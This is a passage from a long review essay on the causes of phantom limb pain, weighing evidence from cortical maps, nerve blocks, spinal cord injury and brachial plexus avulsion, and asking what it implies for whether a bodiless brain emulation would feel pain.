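Schone and colleagues applied this "winner-takes-all" method to their own participants twice, once with the phantom hand among the candidate body parts and once with only the lips and feet. Leaving out the hand was enough to make it look as if other body parts had taken over its area.

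But the method can't explain every earlier result, because Flor and colleagues measured how far the lips' response had shifted rather than which body part produced the strongest response at each spot. The stronger reason to doubt their finding is that the later studies of phantom movement, including the scans before and after amputation, found no sign of the lips in the hand area.

### Objections and newer evidence

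Some researchers think the 2025 study rules out less than it seems to. In *Adult human cortex does not reorganize after amputation*, Askham (2025) quotes the neuroscientist Ben Godde, who was not involved in the study and objects that its participants moved their fingers, whereas the monkeys' maps came from touch. A map driven by commands from the motor areas could stay the same while the map for touch changed. Makin, who led the study, replies that pursing the lips also stimulates touch receptors, and the lips' area did not move. This is a good answer for the lips, but researchers cannot run the equivalent test on a missing hand.

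Godde also suggests that the participants' maps might have changed before the first scan, because disease had already reduced the signals from their arms. That seems unlikely, since their hand activity before surgery was normal compared with the control group's. His remaining objection is partly about what counts as reorganisation. If losing a hand exposes existing weak responses to the lips, he would still call that reorganisation, because the neurons now respond differently. The neurologist John Krakauer answers that the original claim was that one body part takes over another's function, and that this doesn't happen. Askham also reports that Makin concedes other aspects of the hand's representation may have shifted.

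The brain's map of a missing hand can persist even as the area containing it changes. In two of the three amputees in the 2016 study, moving the intact hand activated the missing hand's area more than it would in other people, yet that area still contained a finger map. Kikkert and colleagues suggest that inputs may get rerouted below the cortex, mainly in the brainstem, so that new signals reach an area that keeps its old map.

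Rerouted input can change what a scanner shows. In *Cutting a nerve of the hand alters the organization of digit maps*, Weber, Marshall and colleagues (2026) applied vibration to the fingertips of 21 people whose severed hand nerves had been repaired. Their finger maps differed from those of 30 healthy people, especially around the middle finger, but the altered maps showed no link with pain. Regrowing nerve fibres have nothing to guide them and may end up in the wrong finger, so scrambled signals could be reaching an unchanged map in the cortex. Because these maps came from touch, they partly answer Godde's point. Maps for touch do change, but perhaps only because the wiring outside the brain has changed. This suggests that engineers could scramble an emulation's intact hand map by connecting the fingers of its simulated body in the wrong order.

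Some researchers still support the takeover account. *Ipsilateral inhibitory rTMS restores interhemispheric motor cortex balance* (2026) describes two amputees in whom the stump's area of the motor cortex was enlarged. After a course of magnetic stimulation, both the enlargement and the pain decreased. *The Efficacy of Therapies for Phantom Limb Pain in Amputees* (2026) reviews seven studies and concludes that measurable changes in the cortex accompanied successful treatment. But pain relief could itself change activity in these areas, for instance because people move differently when they hurt less. The stimulation study is also weak evidence against the newer findings, because it had only two patients and mapped the motor cortex rather than S1.

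The sample was also small, with only three people, all of whom had a planned operation for a disease. A soldier who loses an arm in an explosion might respond differently. The results from the older amputees also support persistence, but the case for it applies only to brains that developed with the limb. *Global remapping of the sensory homunculus emerges early in childhood development* (2026) found that in people born without a hand, other body parts do activate the missing hand's area.

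### Phantoms that appear within minutes

Phantom sensations can appear within minutes, too soon to depend on slow rewiring, which would take weeks or months. Before some arm operations, anaesthetists numb the brachial plexus, the network of nerves that serves the arm. Ronald Melzack and Philip Bromage found that many patients then felt a phantom arm, although the real one was still attached and uninjured.

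Patients usually felt the phantom in a different place from the real arm. Most felt it resting on the chest or abdomen, even when the arm was lying on the operating table, so the phantom wasn't just a memory of the arm's position when feeling stopped. Pazzaglia and colleagues think the shared position suggests that these phantoms have a common basis. The sensation often faded as the anaesthetic wore off, though in some people it lasted longer.

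Nerve fibres can't grow in a few minutes, but existing connections can become more active when competing input drops. The nerve block therefore rules out slow takeover as a cause of these phantoms, but the brain may still have changed in faster ways. The block also leaves the ganglia beside the spinal cord connected to the cord, so some signals could still reach the brain. The man with the torn nerves is evidence that phantoms don't need these signals, because he had a vivid phantom hand with no working connection to the arm.

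These patients had healthy brains and uninjured arms and lost only the signals, so in this respect they resemble an emulation without input more closely than amputees do. If an emulation's hand signals stopped, it might feel a phantom hand almost at once, perhaps in a position that the original person's hand had not been in. Pazzaglia and colleagues describe where the phantom arms seemed to be, but not whether they hurt.

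### From a lasting map to pain

This evidence supports premise 1 well for a brain that once had the limb, and it partly supports premise 2. Electrical stimulation of the cortex can produce phantom sensations in amputees, so brain activity can still be felt as coming from the missing part. But an inactive map need not produce any feeling. The scans show what happens when people try to move a phantom, and an emulation that wasn't trying to move might have no sense of its hands.

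Two of Schone and colleagues' three participants have phantom pain even though the lips haven't taken over the hand's area of the map, so that kind of takeover isn't necessary for pain. The third has a well-preserved hand map and no pain, so a preserved map isn't sufficient for pain. These maps don't show why she differs from the other two.

One possible difference is how excitable the cortex has become. Schone and colleagues did not find the increased activity that homeostatic plasticity might produce, and conclude that such changes are marginal after amputation. But they compared activity during movement with activity at rest, so a constant increase in firing in the hand area could have cancelled out. Weber and colleagues found stronger responses than normal in people with repaired nerves, and think reduced inhibition in the cortex is the best explanation. Neither group studied a brain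 that had lost all input, where any such change might be much larger.

An emulation with no body would have been safe from takeover, so the decline of the takeover account removes one reason for optimism about emulations. An emulation with a lasting map of the limb would still be safe from phantom pain if the signals that trigger the pain come from the injured nerves, which it would lack, but not if they come from the brain itself.

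## Where phantom pain starts

A pain generator is the place whose activity starts a pain and whose silencing stops it. The second condition is much easier to test, but silencing a relay also stops the pain. Suppose the shock-like pains in a man's phantom foot start in a cut nerve in his thigh. The signals reach his brain through the spinal cord, so numbing the cord would stop the pain even though the cord only relays them.

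An amplifier makes a signal stronger. If oversensitive cells in the spinal cord turned a faint tingle from the thigh into a zap, calming those cells would leave the tingle. A mere correlate changes along with the pain but doesn't contribute to it. In people who have lost an arm, the hand area of S1 might be a mere correlate. It could become more active whenever the injured nerves fire, while the pain depends on other parts of the brain. Silencing the hand area would then leave the pain unchanged.

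Researchers can look for where phantom pain starts by blocking the nerve pathway from the stump to the brain at different points. If the pain survives a complete block, it must start on the brain's side of the block. If it stops, it probably starts at the block or closer to the stump, though the brain might be producing the pain and need some input to keep doing so.

### The injured nerve and the spinal cord

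When surgeons cut a nerve, the fibres still attached to the ganglion start to grow back but have nothing to grow into, so they form a neuroma, a tangle of nerve tissue at the end of the stump. Wu and colleagues report that in the first weeks most fibres end in smooth swellings and sprout very little. The neuroma is most excitable at this stage, so the swellings are probably the main source of its stray impulses. Sodium channels, the pores that let a nerve cell fire, build up in the damaged tissue, and neuromas from people with neuropathic pain contain more of them. In rats, fine fibres in a neuroma fired without any stimulus, responded to pressure and stopped firing under lidocaine, a local anaesthetic that blocks sodium channels.

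The injury also affects the cell bodies in the dorsal root ganglia, which can start firing on their own. Vaso, Adahan and colleagues (2014), in *Peripheral nervous system origin of phantom limb pain*, cite direct comparisons in which the ganglia produced more spontaneous firing than neuromas did. They also cite Nystrom and Hagbarth, who numbed the neuromas in people's stumps while recording from the nerve. Tapping the stump no longer set off impulses, but steady background firing continued, probably from the ganglion.

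These impulses can change the spinal cord. Fibres that signal damage release glutamate, which excites cells in the dorsal horn. If the fibres fire repeatedly, the cells respond more and more strongly. This effect, called wind-up, ends when the firing does. Central sensitisation is a rise in excitability that can outlast the firing and make ordinary touch painful. Subedi and Grossberg (2011) add in *Phantom Limb Pain* that fibres not normally involved in pain may sprout into the layer of the dorsal horn that receives damage signals, and that the cord may lose some of the inhibition from the brain.

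*K+ Channels in Primary Afferents and Their Role in Nerve Injury-Induced Pain* reports that researchers think spontaneous firing in the injured nerves drives this sensitisation. If so, the cord amplifies signals that start in the nerves. It could also generate signals itself if its cells kept firing without input from the nerve. Those cells do fire in bursts after an injury, but Vaso and colleagues attribute most of this firing to signals from outside the cord.

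### Accounts that put the cause in the brain

Inhibition may weaken in the brain as well. Wu and colleagues describe a loss of signalling by GABA, an inhibitory transmitter, in both the spinal cord and the cortex of amputees. Cells that inhibition normally restrains might then fire with little or no input. This doesn't require a stump, so it could happen in an emulation. However, weaker inhibition would explain the excess activity better than it would explain why that activity hurts.

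Electrical stimulation of the primary somatosensory cortex (S1) rarely causes pain. Stimulating the thalamus can produce phantom pain in amputees, so activity that begins there may be enough to cause it. But those experiments used electrodes to start the activity, so they don't show that the thalamus ever starts it on its own.

Ronald Melzack proposed that a network spread across the brain, which he called the neuromatrix, combines signals from the body, vision and emotion into the experience of the body. He thought that without the limb's signals, the network's output becomes abnormal and the person feels pain. Harris suggested in 1999 that the pain comes from a mismatch between the movement a person intends and the feedback they get, much as motion sickness comes from a mismatch between the eyes and the balance organs. If so, trying to move a phantom should hurt, but *Theoretical foundations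 of Progressive Motor Training (PMT) for Phantom Limb Pain* cites several studies showing that people who can move their phantoms tend to have less pain.

Ortiz-Catalan (2018), in *The Stochastic Entanglement and Phantom Motor Execution Hypotheses*, objects that such theories don't explain how the circuits for a missing limb come to activate the circuits for pain. He argues that in a healthy person, the two become active together only when something harmful happens. Amputation leaves the limb's circuits idle and unstable. They fire at random, and some of this firing coincides with activity in the pain circuits. Connections between cells that fire together grow stronger, so a chance link can become lasting, and activity in the idle circuits can then set off pain. He calls this random linking "stochastic entanglement".

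Chance would explain why some amputees never have phantom pain and why the pain starts at once in some people and years later in others. Chance could also account for almost any result, but Ortiz-Catalan makes predictions that could fail. Blind amputees should have phantom pain about as often as sighted ones. Phantom pain should also be more common after the loss of an arm than a leg, because losing an arm leaves more circuits idle. The evidence on the second prediction is mixed. Ortiz-Catalan cites studies that found more phantom pain after the loss of an arm, and Subedi and Grossberg report the same pattern, but other surveys have found more after the loss of a leg.

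Another difficulty he acknowledges is that some amputees still have phantom pain after surgeons connect the cut nerves to new muscles, which lets them control a prosthesis with the limb's original circuits. He attributes the pain to most of those circuits remaining idle, because these prostheses typically allow up to three kinds of movement, compared with 27 for a real hand.

His definition of phantom pain is narrower than the usual one because it excludes pain caused by stimulating the fibres that once signalled damage in the limb, which he calls nociceptive pain. If a nerve block showed that someone's pain came from those fibres, he could say it was never phantom pain in his sense. On the usual definition, his hypothesis could explain at most some cases. Those cases still matter for emulations, because a no-input emulation would have idle circuits for its entire body.

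### Numbing the nerves

In *Effects of Regional Anesthesia on Phantom Limb Pain*, Birbaumer and colleagues (1997) numbed the nerves of the residual arm in ten amputees, six of whom had phantom pain. The pain almost disappeared in three of the six. In those three, the shift in the S1 map that causes phantom pain according to the takeover account also disappeared, an average change of about 20 mm. The map hardly changed in the other three or in the four people without pain.

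Birbaumer and colleagues thought the shift might be causing the pain. Vaso and colleagues point out that impulses from the injured nerves could cause both the shift and the pain. That explanation fits the three people who got relief, but in the other three the pain continued despite the block. Similar failures had led most researchers to look for the cause in the brain instead of the nerves.

Vaso and colleagues thought that earlier researchers had blocked the nerves in the wrong place. An anaesthetic injected into the arm or leg can't stop impulses that start in the ganglia, which are closer to the spinal cord. They therefore injected lidocaine at the spine in leg amputees at one centre in Albania and one in Israel.

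Eleven people received it in the fluid around the nerve roots in the lower back. Their phantom pain had averaged 7.1 out of 10, and all 11 lost it, usually within ten minutes. The pain generally began to return after two or three hours. In 13 people, including eight of those 11, the doctors injected it beside the ganglion, in the opening where a nerve leaves the spine. The pain disappeared in 11 of the 13 and fell by about 60% and 90% in the other two.

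One of the 13 was a 57-year-old man from Kosovo who had lost a foot to a land mine 11 years earlier. His phantom big toe felt tightly bound, and he rated the pain at 5 to 6. The doctors first told him they were about to inject something but injected nothing, then injected saline and a contrast dye without telling him. He noticed no change. They then secretly injected lidocaine, and within two minutes he said, without being asked, that the painful tightness had gone except along one edge of the toe. He could still feel his other phantom toes, which had never hurt, until an injection at the next ganglion up removed them too.

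Another man had lost both legs. An injection on the right stopped the pain in his right leg only, and one on the left a week later stopped the pain in his left leg only. If the drug had acted through the bloodstream or spread to the spinal cord, each injection should have stopped the pain in both legs.

To find out whether the pain started in the neuroma or the ganglion, Vaso and colleagues gave 15 more amputees 0.3% lidocaine beside the ganglia. In theory, this solution is too dilute to stop impulses already travelling up from the stump, but strong enough to prevent new ones from starting in the ganglion. Ten people reported complete relief, four 75 to 95% relief and one 50%. Their stumps did not go numb, and they could walk on their prostheses moments later. Vaso and colleagues conclude that phantom pain starts mainly in the ganglion.

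That is the weakest part of the argument. The 15 people received the injection as a treatment, mixed with a steroid and without dummy injections for comparison. Even if a stump isn't numb, some of its pain fibres may have stopped carrying impulses. The evidence that blocking at the spine relieves the pain is stronger, because the first 13 people didn't know what each injection contained. But the staff did know, and no group received only placebo.

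*Ambulatory continuous peripheral nerve blocks to treat postamputation phantom limb pain* (Ilfeld, Khatibi and colleagues, 2021) reports a much more rigorous trial with 144 people. The researchers placed thin tubes beside the main nerves of the residual arm or leg, further out than the ganglia. Everyone first received lidocaine through the tubes, and median phantom pain fell from 5 to 0 within 20 minutes.

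If most phantom pain starts in the ganglia, a block in the limb should not work this well. Vaso and colleagues had tried such blocks in two patients, and numbed neuromas in two, with little effect on the phantom pain. But Ilfeld and colleagues had no comparison group for the fall in pain within 20 minutes, and their patients had also received a sedative and the opioid fentanyl.

The next stage added a comparison group. For six days, half the patients received ropivacaine, a longer-acting anaesthetic, and half received saline, without patients or staff being told which. *Immediate Effects of a Continuous Peripheral Nerve Block* (Ilfeld, Khatibi and colleagues, 2021) reports that on the first day median phantom pain was 0 with ropivacaine and 3.3 with saline. Some patients may have guessed their group from how numb the limb was, but the difference is still good evidence that signals from the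 residual limb contribute to many people's phantom pain.

The two teams' results may be compatible. Vaso and colleagues suggest that people may feel pain only when the total activity from several sources passes a threshold. Numbing the limb could bring the total below the threshold in one person, while in another the ganglia might fire enough to cause pain by themselves.

Four weeks after the trial began, and about three weeks after the infusion ended, average phantom pain was 3.0 in the ropivacaine group and 4.5 in the saline group. After adjustment for other differences, the gap was 1.3 points (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 2.2). The groups had differed little between days 7 and 21, but the researchers used a stricter statistical threshold for those days, so the benefit may not have disappeared and returned. Little of the benefit seemed to remain after a year.

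If a nerve generates the pain, it should start causing pain again when the anaesthetic wears off. If the relief at four weeks is real, the block must have changed something that recovers more slowly, perhaps the sensitised spinal cord or the brain.

### What relief from a block shows

Phantom pain might be sustained by activity going round a loop that includes the nerves. Blocking the nerves could then stop the pain even if they weren't producing it by themselves, just as unplugging a microphone stops the feedback between it and a loudspeaker. Ilfeld and colleagues based their trial on the idea that such loops sustain the pain. They conclude that abnormal input from the nerves often maintains phantom pain, but accept that their trial can't establish its exact cause.

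When Vaso and colleagues numbed one ganglion, the man's phantom big toe stopped hurting, even though the rest of his body was still sending signals to his brain. If his brain was producing the pain and needed input to sustain it, that input had to come from the nerves of that part of the body.

Medznat's *Axillary blockade of the brachial plexus found to resolve phantom limb cramp* summarises the case of a forearm amputee who had constant pain in the phantom hand. Touching the patient's face also made the hand cramp painfully. A nerve block in the arm stopped both the pain and the cramp, but the patient still felt a touch on the phantom. In this patient, the brain could therefore produce a phantom touch without the arm's nerves, but not the pain. It seems to have altered or amplified pain that depended on those nerves.

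*Development of Phantom Limb Pain after Femoral Nerve Block*, however, describes a patient whose phantom pain appeared after a block, and Vaso and colleagues mention rare reports of dormant phantom pain returning after a spinal anaesthetic. If silencing the nerves brings on pain, the brain or spinal cord may be generating it. Vaso and colleagues suggest instead that the injection itself, if cold or too fast, briefly excited the ganglia or the cord. Ilfeld and colleagues looked for this reaction after the first injections and found none, but one patient's phantom pain increased two days into the infusion and settled after a doctor removed the tubes.

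Vaso and colleagues go too far when they say that firing in the nerves also produces the phantom limb itself. Painless phantom sensations did disappear in all but one of the 11 people who had the spinal injection. But the man with the torn nerves had a vivid phantom hand without any signals from his arm.

Nerve firing may not be enough to cause pain, either. Every amputee has cut nerves, but more than a third have no phantom pain. Vaso and colleagues think the difference depends largely on which types of fibre are firing. Some people's spinal cords or brains could equally be amplifying the same signals more than others' do.

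### The dispute since 2014

Tamar Makin's group came to favour the nerves as the source of phantom pain after its scans linked worse pain to more activity in the brain area for the missing hand. Kikkert and colleagues call for more research on signals from the residual nerves. In *Phantom limb pain* (2021), Makin asks why the treatment of a condition with a real physiological basis still attracts so much "mystery and myth".

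A reply to Vaso and colleagues on the IASP website argues that processes in the nerves and the brain could be complementary. They probably are, if the brain amplifies signals from the nerves. But the reply's evidence is the link between phantom pain and changes in the brain, which can't show where the pain starts.

Recent reviews still disagree about how much the nerves contribute to phantom pain. Wu and colleagues (2025) call them a key factor but not the only one, because the pain can begin immediately after an amputation and nerve blocks don't always stop it. The failure of some blocks is weaker evidence than it seems, since a block in the limb misses the ganglia. *How Do Peripheral Neurons and Glial Cells Participate in Pain Alleviation* (2025) argues that many researchers have emphasised central sensitisation and played down the role of the nerves, although abnormal signals from the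 nerves cause several common kinds of chronic pain. *EEG-based brain–computer interface with immersive virtual reality for phantom limb pain* (2026) still presents reorganisation of the cortex as one of the leading explanations.

Few trials are good enough to help show where phantom pain starts. *Systematic review of the effectiveness of local anaesthetics* (2025) started with 357 publications and found only one eligible trial in people with established phantom pain, the one by Ilfeld and colleagues. *Analgesia after dorsal root ganglionic injection under CT-guidance* (Grant, Caneris and colleagues, 2023) adds some support for the idea that the ganglion is the source. Lidocaine injected into the ganglion itself gave marked but temporary relief, though in only one patient.

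A trial with 203 participants tests whether a week-long nerve block around the time of an amputation prevents chronic phantom pain. Tundra Space's *Improving Postamputation Functioning by Decreasing Phantom Limb Pain and Opioid Use* lists its completion date as November 2026. A positive result would suggest that early nerve signals help cause the pain, but it wouldn't show where established pain starts. A placebo-controlled repeat of the dilute lidocaine test would reveal more about that.

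Whether the nerves start phantom pain or only sustain it matters less for a no-input emulation, which would get no signals from them in either case. It matters more for a crude-body emulation. If the brain can produce phantom pain but needs signals from the limb to sustain it, a simulated limb might supply them.

This reassurance comes from blocks that were short compared with the life of an emulation. The longest in Vaso and colleagues' study kept the pain away for 12 days. *Theoretical foundations of Progressive Motor Training* describes a study in which only 1 of 14 people with a numbed arm reported phantom pain, which suggests that a few hours without signals from an intact limb seldom cause pain. But slower changes in the brain might take weeks or months to cause pain, and some people with a completely severed spinal cord feel pain in legs that have sent the brain no signals through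 the cord for years.

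## Pain after spinal cord injury and torn nerve roots

People with a completely severed spinal cord are the closest human comparison for a brain that has lost its body, but only a rough one. Someone with a break at chest height still receives signals from the arms, the face and the vagus nerve, and the cord above the break still works. People whose arm nerves have torn away from the cord have lost less of the body, but the position of the tear makes it easier to work out where their pain starts.

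### Pain at the level of the injury and below it

Doctors classify neuropathic pain after a spinal cord injury by where the person feels it. At-level pain is felt in a band around the body at the height of the injury, or within about three dermatomes below it (a dermatome is the strip of skin that one spinal nerve serves). Below-level pain is felt further down. *Neuropathic Pain in the Emergency Setting* notes that at-level pain can come from damaged nerve roots as well as from the cord, while below-level pain comes from the central nervous system. Below-level pain is therefore the better guide to what an emulation would feel, since an emulation would have no damaged roots.

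A pooled analysis of 24 studies and 6,318 people found neuropathic pain of some kind in 57% and below-level pain in about 30% (cited in Chen, Ai and colleagues, 2026, *Thalamic remodeling underlying below-level neuropathic pain following spinal cord injury*). An earlier pooled estimate was 19% for at-level pain and 27% for below-level pain (cited in Falci, Morse and colleagues, 2024, *Neuropathic pain relief and altered brain networks after dorsal root entry zone*).

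Losing more input does not seem to make pain more likely after spinal cord injury. The larger analysis found no clear link between below-level pain and the severity of the injury, and *Cellular therapies for treating pain associated with spinal cord injury* states that neuropathic pain is more common after incomplete injuries. This is another reason not to estimate an emulation's pain from the amount of input it lacks.

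Below-level pain tends to start later than at-level pain. Among 100 patients followed for 26 weeks after injury, 36% had at-level pain and only 16% had below-level pain. Below-level pain usually appears within a year but can take up to five. Studies differ on how often neuropathic pain begins in the early months. In *Assessment of neuropathic pain after spinal cord injury using quantitative pain drawings*, 17 of 20 people said their neuropathic pain had begun within six months, nine of them within the first month. In *Vitamin D deficiency and neuropathic pain in chronic spinal cord injury*, only 11 of 96 people with such pain dated it to the first three months. Both studies mixed at-level with below-level pain, and most participants were recalling an onset years earlier.

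Because of this delay, an emulation that felt no pain in its first week without a body might still develop it months later.

Of the people in the vitamin D study who had neuropathic pain, 43% described it as burning and 29% compared it to an electric shock. Others with cord injuries describe pricking, cold, or a crushing grip. Amputees use much the same words for phantom pain.

### Pain after surgeons removed part of the cord

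Some paraplegics have had such severe pain below the level of their injury that surgeons removed one or more whole segments of the spinal cord to stop it. Melzack and Loeser (1978), in *Phantom body pain in paraplegics*, described patients who still had severe pain after this operation. Signals could not have crossed the gap in the cord, either along surviving fibres or by jumping it.

Melzack and Loeser considered only one other route possible, the sympathetic chain, a string of nerve tissue that runs beside the spine, outside the cord. Blocking it on both sides did not relieve the pain. Many of the cuts were also higher than the segments where nerves from the bladder, rectum and leg blood vessels enter the cord. Depression might have made the pain worse, but they found no evidence that it was the cause. They concluded that the pain arose above the cut and that the loss of input might help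 produce it. They proposed that incoming signals normally control groups of cells along the sensory pathways, and that these cells fire in long, abnormal bursts when the signals stop.

"Above the cut" includes the rest of the spinal cord as well as the brain. After a cut at chest height, the cord above it still has its dorsal horn and working roots, and the abnormal bursts could start there. The 1978 cases therefore show that severe leg pain doesn't need signals travelling up the cord from the legs, but not that a brain could produce the pain by itself.

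Melzack (1990) later went further in *Phantom limbs and the concept of a neuromatrix*, using the same cases to argue that the explanation must be in the brain. He accepted that cord cells above a break become overactive, but doubted that a "jumble" of impulses could produce a cramp in a particular muscle, or a phantom leg that moves in step with the rest of the body. This is a good reason to think that the brain gives the experience its form, but the pain could still start in the cord, with the brain turning disorderly signals into an orderly sensation.

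Painless phantoms are easier to attribute to the brain. According to Melzack, almost everyone with a complete break in the spinal cord at chest level feels a phantom of the lower body. One man, thrown from his motorcycle and paralysed from the chest down, felt for up to 15 hours that he was still sitting on it. He knew his legs were stretched out and tried to bring the phantom legs down to match them, but couldn't. A newly started emulation might also feel stuck in the original person's last posture, although numbed arms usually seem to move to a new position.

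### Whether signals can get round the break

Scott Falci, a neurosurgeon in Colorado, disputes the conclusion that the pain must start above the cut. He operates on the dorsal root entry zone, the part of the cord where sensory roots enter, which includes the outer layers of the dorsal horn. His team inserts an electrode, records the activity at each level and burns the spots that fire abnormally.

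*Spinal cord injury below-level neuropathic pain relief with dorsal root entry zone* describes three people with completely severed spinal cords. Earlier operations above the injury had failed to relieve their pain. Falci's team then operated only below the injury, and all three had complete or nearly complete relief over follow-up of 18 months to 11 years. If the cords were completely severed, the pain was generated below the injury, and its signals must have reached the brain by a route other than the cord. Falci suspects the sympathetic nerves. He and his colleagues argue that earlier blocks of these nerves were not complete enough or long enough to rule this out.

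In the 2024 study, Falci and colleagues operated on eight people whose injuries doctors had classed as complete. They found abnormal firing both above and below the injury. About 12 days after surgery, all eight were almost free of pain. In six, the surgeons had burned every abnormal spot they found. A year later, five of those six still had complete or nearly complete relief, and the sixth had about 50% relief. The other two had refused surgery above the injury for fear of losing function, and their pain came back within two months. This suggests the firing just above the injury contributed to the pain, though one of the two had also developed an unstable spine.

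These results are hard to judge because nobody had sham surgery and the 2018 report covered only three unusual patients. Ferraresi, Basso and colleagues (2020), in *Dorsal root entry zone lesion*, found the same kind of operation ineffective for pain from spinal cord injury. Falci's patients reported that a skin sore or urinary infection made their pain worse, even when the sore or infection was in a part of the body they couldn't feel. Signals could have been bypassing the injury, or, as Melzack and Loeser recognized, trouble below the injury could have changed the circulation in a way the nervous system above the injury detected.

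Falci's evidence puts the pain generator in the spinal cord, whichever side of the injury matters more, so a copy of the brain alone would leave it out.

### The thalamus and fibres that survive

Of the parts of the nervous system that an emulation would include, the thalamus is the most likely site of a pain generator. Chen and colleagues describe a study comparing 12 people who had complete injuries and below-level pain with 11 who had similar injuries but no pain. The group with pain had less of the inhibitory transmitter GABA in the thalamus, relative to a reference chemical, and less blood flow around one of its main inhibitory regions. This fits the idea that weakened inhibition contributes to the pain, but the researchers scanned each person only once, so the pain might have caused these differences. Comparing people with severe pain to people with little, Falci and colleagues found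 no difference in the thalamus's connections.

In rats, a signalling molecule called CCL21 builds up in the thalamus after the spinal cord is bruised. When researchers blocked CCL21 there, the rats became less sensitive and their thalamic cells responded less to touch, but the cells' firing at rest didn't change. Numbing and then cutting the cord lowered the amount of CCL21 in the thalamus, which suggests that signals from the cord were helping to maintain the buildup.

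Chen and colleagues also review an experiment that is more worrying for emulations. Researchers damaged the spinothalamic tract in rats, the main pathway for pain and temperature. About two weeks later, they cut slices from the thalamus and kept them alive in a dish. The slices fired in more bursts than normal, although they were no longer connected to the body or the rest of the brain. A drug that stopped the bursts also made living rats less sensitive, but it acted on the whole animal, so this effect may not have come from the thalamus. The slices can't show whether the bursts hurt, and a rat pulling its paw away from a probe isn't a measure of the spontaneous pain that patients describe. Still, the experiment suggests that lost input can leave the thalamus itself abnormally active. Melzack reports that removing sensory areas of the thalamus or cortex failed to relieve phantom limb pain,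 so the thalamus is unlikely to be the only source of such pain.

A simpler explanation for many patients is that some fibres survived. Doctors class an injury as complete by examining what the person can feel and move, and the examination can miss living fibres. Chen and colleagues cite a study of 11 people with complete injuries in which researchers applied touch or normally painful stimuli to skin that had no feeling. In six of them, the part of S1 that represents that skin responded.

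Surviving fibres might make pain more likely. *Tissue bridges predict neuropathic pain emergence after spinal cord injury* suggests that fibres in the strips of spared tissue beside an injury gradually become active again, which would help explain why the pain is delayed. Other researchers have found that people with wider strips soon after the injury tend to have more neuropathic pain later. If surviving fibres do contribute to pain, poor input could be worse than none, and the emulation with a crude body might be worse off than the one with no input.

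The evidence that surviving fibres explain the pain is mixed. In *Multimodal sensory evaluation of neuropathic spinal cord injury pain*, heat on the skin below the injury produced no measurable brain response in 9 of 12 people with pain and 9 of 12 without it. Surviving fibres also can't explain the pain of Melzack and Loeser's patients, who had a gap in the spinal cord where those fibres would have been.

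### The hand map after a neck injury

The amputees who kept a finger map mostly still had nerves connecting the stump to the brain. People with tetraplegia, paralysis from an injury to the cord in the neck, are a harder test of whether the map survives. Kikkert, Pfyffer and colleagues (2021), in *Finger somatotopy is preserved after tetraplegia but deteriorates over time*, scanned 14 of them, between six months and 33 years after injury, along with 18 people without injuries. The participants moved one finger at a time, or tried to if they couldn't.

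As a group, the tetraplegic participants had finger maps that did not differ measurably from normal. Two of them had no visible spared tissue at the injury. One couldn't move or feel his hands at all and the other had lost nearly all hand function, yet both had typical maps four years after the injury. As with the amputees, signals from the motor areas may keep the map active, though paying attention to a finger might also be enough.

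The maps were less typical in people who had been injured for longer. Time since injury accounted for about 40% of the variation, and some of those injured longest had maps partway between those of uninjured people and those of people born without a hand. Kikkert and colleagues contrast this with amputees, whose maps do not become less typical over decades. They suggest that amputees' maps last because the cut nerves keep firing and the stump muscles stay in use.

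An emulation with no body would have neither, so its hand map might fade over the years. This is uncertain because the study compared different people instead of following the same people over time, and the amputee with the torn arm nerves still had a finger map after 31 years.

A fading map would not necessarily relieve the pain. When Falci and colleagues asked people with spinal cord injuries to imagine tapping their feet, the brain's foot area responded similarly in those with severe pain and those with little, and that response did not change when surgery relieved the pain.

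### Arms torn from the cord

In a motorcycle crash, a violent pull on the arm can tear its nerve roots out of the spinal cord, an injury called brachial plexus avulsion. The arm remains but is paralysed and numb. Many patients also feel a phantom "third arm", which Melzack describes as usually extremely painful. Pazzaglia and colleagues report that phantoms are more common when all the roots have torn than when only some have.

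Chalil, Wang and colleagues (2021) report in *Dorsal Root Entry Zone Lesioning for Brachial Plexus Avulsion Injuries* that up to 90% of patients with these injuries have pain, compared with roughly 64% of amputees. The pain is usually a constant burning or crushing with electric shocks on top, and it tends to be worse when more roots have torn. All seven patients they treated had felt it immediately, so the slow onset of below-level pain does not apply to all pain from lost nerve input.

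The likely reason is that an avulsion breaks the root between the ganglion and the cord, whereas an amputee's ganglion cells remain connected to the cord. After an avulsion, the dorsal horn loses all its input at that level, and its cells begin to fire in bursts like those seen in epilepsy. Lopez and Sdrulla (2021), in *Success with dorsal root entry zone lesioning after a failed trial*, note that tears between the ganglion and the cord cause more severe pain than tears farther from the cord.

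This limits Vaso and colleagues' theory that phantom pain starts mainly in the ganglia. After an avulsion, signals from the ganglia of the torn roots can't enter the cord, however much the ganglia fire. Two of Chalil and colleagues' patients had already had the arm amputated to stop the pain, but they still rated it at 7 and 9 out of 10.

Burning the root entry zone often relieves the pain. Chalil and colleagues gathered 31 reports covering 692 patients, 82% of whom had lost more than half their pain a year after the operation. About 11% had movement problems afterwards, and a similar share had sensory problems.

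All of this evidence comes from case series, with no randomised trials, and the measure of success is rough. One woman's pain score fell from 10 to 4, which counts as a success, but she told the doctors she felt no better. The benefit may also wear off, since Ferraresi and colleagues found that the 74% success rate in their largest group declined with time.

Even with these weaknesses, the surgery is better evidence about where pain starts than most nerve blocks. A block might stop pain only by interrupting signals that start elsewhere, but after the roots are torn, the dorsal horn receives no signals from the arm to pass on. If destroying dorsal horn cells stops the pain, the most natural explanation is that they were generating it, perhaps with some influence from neighbouring roots or the brain. In some patients the pain returned, possibly because the surgeons missed some of the cells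 or because cells higher up had begun to generate it too.

A copy of the brain alone would avoid this source of pain, but a copy of the brain and spinal cord without a body would have a dorsal horn with no input at any level, much as if every root had been torn out. Including more of the nervous system could therefore make the emulation's pain worse.

### People who lose touch but keep pain

Ian Waterman, an Englishman, lost all sense of touch and position below the neck at 19, after an infection in 1971. The illness destroyed his large sensory fibres but spared the thinner ones that carry pain and temperature. His motor nerves still worked, and the neurologist Jonathan Cole has described how he learned to walk again by watching his limbs. A Canadian woman known in the literature as GL has a similar loss.

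Waterman doesn't know where his limbs are unless he can see them, which is nearly the opposite of having a phantom. Accounts of the two cases are mainly about movement, and neither person is known for phantom limbs or for chronic pain from the lost input, though that is weaker evidence than a careful report that they have neither. Two people also can't establish much, because most people with cord injuries have no below-level pain either. But the contrast with avulsion is striking, since Waterman lost touch from nearly his whole body and an avulsion affects one arm.

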